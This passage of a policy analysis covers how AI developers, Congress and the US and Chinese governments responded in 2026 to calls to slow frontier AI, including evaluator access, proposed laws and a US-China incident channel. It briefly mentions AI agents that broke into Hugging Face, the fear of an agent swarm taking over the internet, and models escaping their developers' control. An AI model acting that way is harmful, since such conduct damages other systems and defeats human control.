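Berkowitz reports that David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down on their own. Sacks wrote that a refusal would show their appeal was merely a "bid for regulatory capture" or an election stunt. Regulatory capture means that companies shape rules to serve themselves, for instance by making compliance too expensive for smaller competitors. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya similarly accused Amodei of trying to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic.

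In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objected to letting the industry police itself. Karpf noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that preserved everyone's position would benefit the leader most. This gives outsiders a reason to distrust rules that Anthropic writes, but it doesn't show that the danger is invented. Limits on CFCs worked even though DuPont stood to profit from them.

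Sacks's dare is a fair but limited test of sincerity. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company that wants everyone to slow down still loses by slowing down alone, so refusing the dare would not prove that it was lying. However, a company can take many precautions whatever its rivals do. Altman conceded this when he said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety.

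The exemption matters for the second step of Amodei's plan because American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to delay their next models by six months, customers would wait longer for better products, much as they would if a cartel limited output. Good intentions might not be a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings.

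Each company may legally delay its own models, and companies can probably share safety research and agree on common tests with much less legal risk than if they agreed on a timetable. Congress could also exempt an agreement on pacing or impose the same limit on every company. Critics fear an exemption because it would let a few large companies decide how fast their market moves. A public rule would leave that decision to the government, which would have to be willing to adopt one.

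According to ABC News, President Trump's pushback was one of the main obstacles to a slowdown, along with the profit motive and competition with China. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta also opposed a coordinated slowdown. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as a one-page pact that calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Amodei called it only "a start". The accord is soft law within one country, and Basu mentions no limit on speed among its terms.

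### What the companies have done since

Anthropic kept its promise on evaluators fairly quickly. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun work with employee-like access. The team has six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). OpenAI has promised similar access.

The first results appeared on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR's public disagreement on this point shows that it did more than endorse Anthropic's own account.

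However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and reveal that redactions had occurred, but readers can't check the reasoning. An international inspection would face the same conflict between giving outsiders confidence in the findings and keeping information confidential. The conflict arose here even though Anthropic had invited the inspectors and they came from the same country.

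There is less evidence that the companies actually slowed down. OpenAI said in August that it would slow development of its Astra model because of cybersecurity concerns, but by November it was introducing an updated version, GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic went further. In a second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei committed the company, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training any new model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving future models. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

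The 14-day wait slows research because the company has to keep using its older, weaker model for two weeks each time. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept to the wait throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, full automation of that research would arrive about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. The six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, since researchers can keep improving their methods in the meantime. These figures are medians from an uncertain model, but neither measure seems likely to change much. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compared the offer to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in fog near the Grand Canyon.

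The wait has one advantage over Anthropic's safety policy of early 2026. The policy's main promises to delay depend on what rivals do, while Anthropic announced the wait without such a condition. However, the company can end the experiment whenever it likes.

Investors did not seem to regard the call for a slower pace as a sacrifice. Anthropic had sold shares to the public at $83, after a prospectus that indicated a value above $2 trillion and warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Its shares rose about 8 percent to $98.85 on the news of the second essay. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but a deep limit on the company's main product would more likely have lowered the price. OpenAI did give something up by postponing its own share sale beyond 2026, a delay Altman attributed to safety work. It still sought at least $30 billion from private investors, so the delay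 did not necessarily leave it with less money for development.

Meanwhile the companies kept releasing models. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026). Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra ranked above it. So three of the four developers whose leaders had called for pacing in September held the top three places two months later. The releases give no sign of a slowdown, but they don't rule one out, since work on those models had probably begun before the calls.

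### Giving a speed limit legal force

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed that Congress require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators, and let the government block models that pose an unacceptable risk. His most unusual proposal was a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend, before a much stronger model may help develop its successors. Lifland estimates that a wait of this length, starting in January 2027 and covering every improvement, would delay full automation of AI research by about two months.

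Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and AI companies to stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with both positions but doubts Amodei's premise that careful engineering and moderate caution can make the risks very small.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares three major proposals from members of Congress, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

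| Proposal | Main difference | Limit on the pace of development |
|---|---|---|
| **FRONTIER Act** | No binding federal safety standards | None specified |
| **MONITOR Act** | Approval before an advanced model's release | Indirect, through the time approval takes |
| **SAFE AI Act (draft)** | Government evaluators inside companies, and liability for a model's unintended actions | The government could limit how fast capabilities grow |

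Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have separately proposed to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what Amodei asked for, and a government-imposed limit would also avoid the antitrust problem. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in mid-2028, about ten months after the end of the period in which Amodei feared a swarm could become able to take over the internet. The draft has one Republican backer. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January. However, Trump can veto what they pass.

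An American law could make an agreement with China easier to negotiate, even though it would not bind China. A rival government can trust a statute with inspectors and penalties more than a chief executive's essay.

### The effect of a warning shot

The Hugging Face incident revealed a danger but did limited harm, so it was a warning shot and not a crisis. Amodei gave it as one of two reasons for changing course. The other was faster progress, which the companies could observe in their own work. The employees' statement likewise rests on the prospect of automated research and does not mention the break-in. By the middle of the year, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also called for independent testing. Some of the change therefore came from evidence and argument, and might have come without any incident.

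The incident, the resignation and the approaching elections probably did more to determine the timing. As Birkland found with disasters, an event has more effect when organised groups are ready to use it, and by September the employees had a statement and several researchers had detailed proposals. The incident persuaded companies to request limits, but the measures that followed were much smaller than they had asked for. Developers gained evaluators and a voluntary accord, one of them adopted a two-week wait, and Congress received bills that it has not passed.

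## The United States and China: from refusal to an incident channel

The last step in Amodei's plan is cooperation with authoritarian governments. No limit can cover all frontier models unless both the United States and China accept it. In May 2024, officials from the two countries met in Geneva for their first talks on the risks of AI. They issued no joint statement and held no second round under President Biden.

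### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. The statement was not legally binding, and following it required almost no change in behavior, because American policy already kept a human involved in that decision and no leader has much reason to let software start a nuclear war.

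The statement is also narrow. An AI system could analyse radar data, report an incoming attack and recommend a response, and a president who followed its advice within minutes would still have made the decision. Neither country can check what software the other uses for these tasks. But China did commit itself on a nuclear matter, four months after suspending arms control talks over American weapons sales to Taiwan.

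### A dialogue and a channel

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to start government talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai thought the summit had moved AI into "a more pragmatic framework". DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* called the promise of the new channels uncertain.

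The talks took place in New York in September, just before Xi's state visit to Washington. Wallstreetcn's *中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, citing a Chinese Commerce Ministry briefing, reports that Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led them as part of the two countries' trade negotiations. Combining AI with trade put it before officials with real authority, but it also means a tariff dispute could interrupt the AI talks.

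The White House published the results of the Washington summit in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published them in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The table compares the AI content of the two texts, with the American wording as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

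| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| **Dialogue** | "established the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "agree on the establishment of the China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| **Purpose** | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| **Next meeting** | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| **Channel** | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

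The texts are nearly identical, so officials must have negotiated the wording. The most visible difference is that the White House said the two leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", while the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. This probably has no practical effect, since the Trump administration uses that term for AI in general. The Chinese text also gives November as the date of the next meeting, whereas the American text gives it as the deadline.

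Both texts commit the governments to exchange views and set up a means of contact, but neither mentions limits on AI development. The Chinese text adds that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

### Whether a near miss led to the channel

Wang Zhiyuan's Chinese commentary *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) connects the channel to a CNN report of 18 September. According to this account, American military analysts used a chatbot during the conflict with Iran to assess a Chinese cargo ship, and the chatbot wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces were preparing to board when a senior analyst reread the assessment and found it baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's Foreign Ministry said it was not familiar with the matter.

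Wang points out that the New York talks began two days after CNN's report. This timing is weak evidence of a link, because the leaders had agreed on AI talks in May and Reuters had reported the September date in July. Officials could have known about the ship before the public did, and that knowledge might have persuaded them to add a channel to the dialogue, but neither government has linked the two.

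The agreement to hold talks also came before AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July, so the two governments did not need that warning to start talking, although it gave them more to discuss.

### Testing practices and the Shenzhen understanding

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent set out US aims for the dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected each government to tell the other how it tests advanced models before release and how it makes sure people stay in charge. He also wanted to prevent misunderstandings, and warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries.

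Such an exchange could be more or less open. If American testers explain how they measure whether a model helps a novice make a weapon, Chinese testers can run similar tests on their own models and keep the results to themselves. If both sides also share results, each learns something about the other's most capable systems. Only a rule about what happens to a model that fails would limit either side, and Bessent did not propose one.

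Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. The next day Bessent told the television channel CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI. AsiaOne quotes him describing it in three ways:

- Humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes".
- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
- No "major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

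These versions set different rules. Suppose a general orders an attack and a swarm of drones then chooses its own targets. The first version seems to forbid this, since the drones decide whom to strike. Under the second, the answer depends on whether a single strike counts as a major action. The third allows it, because a human launched the operation. That version would require almost no change from either army, because generals and presidents already order major operations.

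The Chinese account is even vaguer. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". It does not mention military decisions or an agreement about them. This does not prove Bessent wrong, and China has said since 2018 that it supports a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, which it defines narrowly. But the evidence for the Shenzhen understanding is one American official's interview, whereas both governments published the 2024 sentence on nuclear weapons.

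Xi warns of "security risks" in Xinhua's English report, but of "safety risks" in the Xinhua version on the Chinese government's website. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both. An incident channel needs to distinguish security problems, such as a stolen model, from safety problems, such as a model that escapes its developer's control, because a government might want to report only one kind.

Both governments have recently been more reluctant in wider forums. They endorsed a general call for responsible military AI in 2023 but declined to endorse the non-binding declaration in A Coruña in February 2026. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, American diplomats in Geneva also opposed a mandate to negotiate binding rules on autonomous weapons.

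Even less is public about the November session of the AI dialogue. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as scheduled for that month, and neither government appears to have published any result from it.

### What an alert would require

Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to disclose. The governments also have not said who will staff it or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

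In the Hugging Face break-in, an American company's agents attacked another American company. China might have wanted a warning in case the agents moved on to Chinese computers, but the published texts do not make clear whether it would have been entitled to one. To warn China in time, the American government would also have had to learn of the attack quickly. California normally gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, which is far too slow for a warning about agents spreading across the internet.

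A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union was more precise. Each promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. An officer on duty could apply that test, but "AI incident" could mean anything from a chatbot's bad advice to an attack on a power grid.

Chinese commentators have noticed the gap. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* (2026), by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the Chinese state broadcaster, reports that negotiators ran short of time in September and left specific questions for November. It suggests that the two sides first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if a government fails to report one. Agreed consequences for not reporting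 would give the channel something like enforcement. Wang expects a dispute over who decides that an incident seriously threatens national security, since China would not accept an American definition imposed on both.

The published texts give neither country a way to check whether the other is reporting honestly. A government that sends an alert admits that its developers have lost control of something and may reveal what their models can do. If it stays silent, the other side may never find out, or may learn of the incident from its spies or from the victims. Governments also do not always answer each other's calls. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary.

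### Why the American government stops short of limits

Trump's main reason for resisting AI regulation is his belief that it could let China overtake the United States. He has repeatedly made this argument and said that the country ahead in AI "wins", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). After agreeing to the alert system in September, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails for the same reason. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that he also called fears of human extinction from AI a "sick conspiracy" meant to help China.

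Better verification can address distrust, but it would not change the mind of a president who considers the danger invented. Bessent takes the risks more seriously, at least in public, but he also argues that American laboratories must stay ahead because that is the best defence against the "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers use.

Distrust is another obstacle to a training cap. American officials accuse China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American models. Wang recounts that three American agencies made such accusations against six Chinese companies on 8 September, less than two weeks before the New York talks. The talks went ahead, but a government that thinks its rival is stealing its models' capabilities is unlikely to trust that rival's word about a training cap.

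An incident channel avoids these objections because it doesn't slow either country's AI development. It might prevent a war over a mistaken attack while letting the United States keep its chip controls. Wang reports that the American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said those controls were not on the agenda in New York. Disputes over chips also remained unresolved in Shenzhen (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

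### Why the Chinese government wants talks but not a freeze

A cap that froze both countries at their present level would keep China's best models months behind those of the United States and leave Chinese developers with far less computing power. Chinese officials usually make this point by attacking American motives, accusing the United States of suppressing Chinese companies to build a "monopoly of the AI industry".

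Chinese officials suspect that warnings about AI are a trick to help the United States. Amodei's September essay confirmed that suspicion for them, because it called for cooperation with China while supporting continued chip controls. China's Foreign Ministry responded by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook", ABC News reports. Trump has the opposite suspicion, that the warnings are a trick to help China.

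Chinese commentators also doubt that China needs a bargain with the United States. Asia Times (2026) describes a consensus among them that further restrictions will only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. Some thought the Trump administration had asked for AI talks because it feared that China was gaining the advantage.

China has its own plan for global rules. In October 2023 it published a Global AI Governance Initiative, which calls for every country to have an equal say and equal rights to develop AI. In 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. In July 2026 it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly poorer ones. These proposals make China look like a generous supplier, and a cap policed by two great powers would be hard to reconcile with them. Strict rules on releasing models would be too, since Chinese companies seek customers abroad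 with cheap models whose weights anyone can download. The developer can't recall those weights after an alert.

The Chinese government already regulates AI at home. Since August 2023, companies have had to submit generative AI services that could influence public opinion for a security assessment before offering them to the Chinese public. The tests deal largely with illegal and politically sensitive content, and the rules do not cover models that a company develops but does not offer to the public. China therefore has officials who are used to reviewing models before release, while the United States has no federal law requiring such a review. But if the two governments exchange testing practices, Chinese officials may talk mainly about censorship and American officials about biological weapons.

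Talks give China recognition as an equal power, and it gives up little in return. Its government called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*, 2026). Former ambassador Cui Tiankai said there was "a growing need" for cooperation.

### First steps or cheap substitutes

Supporters of the talks do not expect limits soon. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, said before the Washington summit that a formal agreement might be nearly impossible, but that the leaders could "create political space" by acknowledging risks to both countries. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy argue in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the two governments need to get into the habit of talking before an emergency. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)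 reports that Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the working-level contacts as an attempt to make stability last beyond the two leaders' friendship.

The Cold War gives this view some support. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 and signed an agreement on nuclear accidents in 1971. In 1972 they agreed to the first limits on long-range missiles and to rules for preventing collisions between warships. By then the officials involved knew one another and shared a technical vocabulary.

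But the 1971 agreement did not lead to the missile limits, because both came out of the same negotiations. Between the hotline and those limits, the Soviet Union increased its long-range land-based missiles from about 100 to about 1,500. It accepted a ceiling only when it had roughly caught up with the United States. If China reasons the same way, it will keep talking but refuse a cap until its models match American ones, which American policy aims to prevent.

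The record between the United States and China is less encouraging. Their militaries have had a forum on encounters at sea since 1998 and a defence telephone link since 2008, but neither has led to a limit on weapons, and China has broken off military contacts several times over Taiwan.

Critics can fairly say that a channel lets both leaders claim to be dealing with AI while their companies continue as before. Bessent listed the Shenzhen understanding among the main achievements of Trump's trip, although it may require nothing new. But there is little sign that the talks have displaced anything stronger, since neither government was offering a limit. The channel would also be worth having if it prevented one mistaken attack, even without a later treaty.

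Shared testing could contribute more to a later limit than the incident channel could. A treaty that requires a halt when a danger sign appears works only if both governments recognise the sign, which is more likely if their testers already measure the same abilities in the same way. Gilad Abiri, writing in Caixin, suggests that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. If they agreed on such duties, some companies would have to delay or change a product. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where decisions on tariff cuts and the trade truce are also pending.
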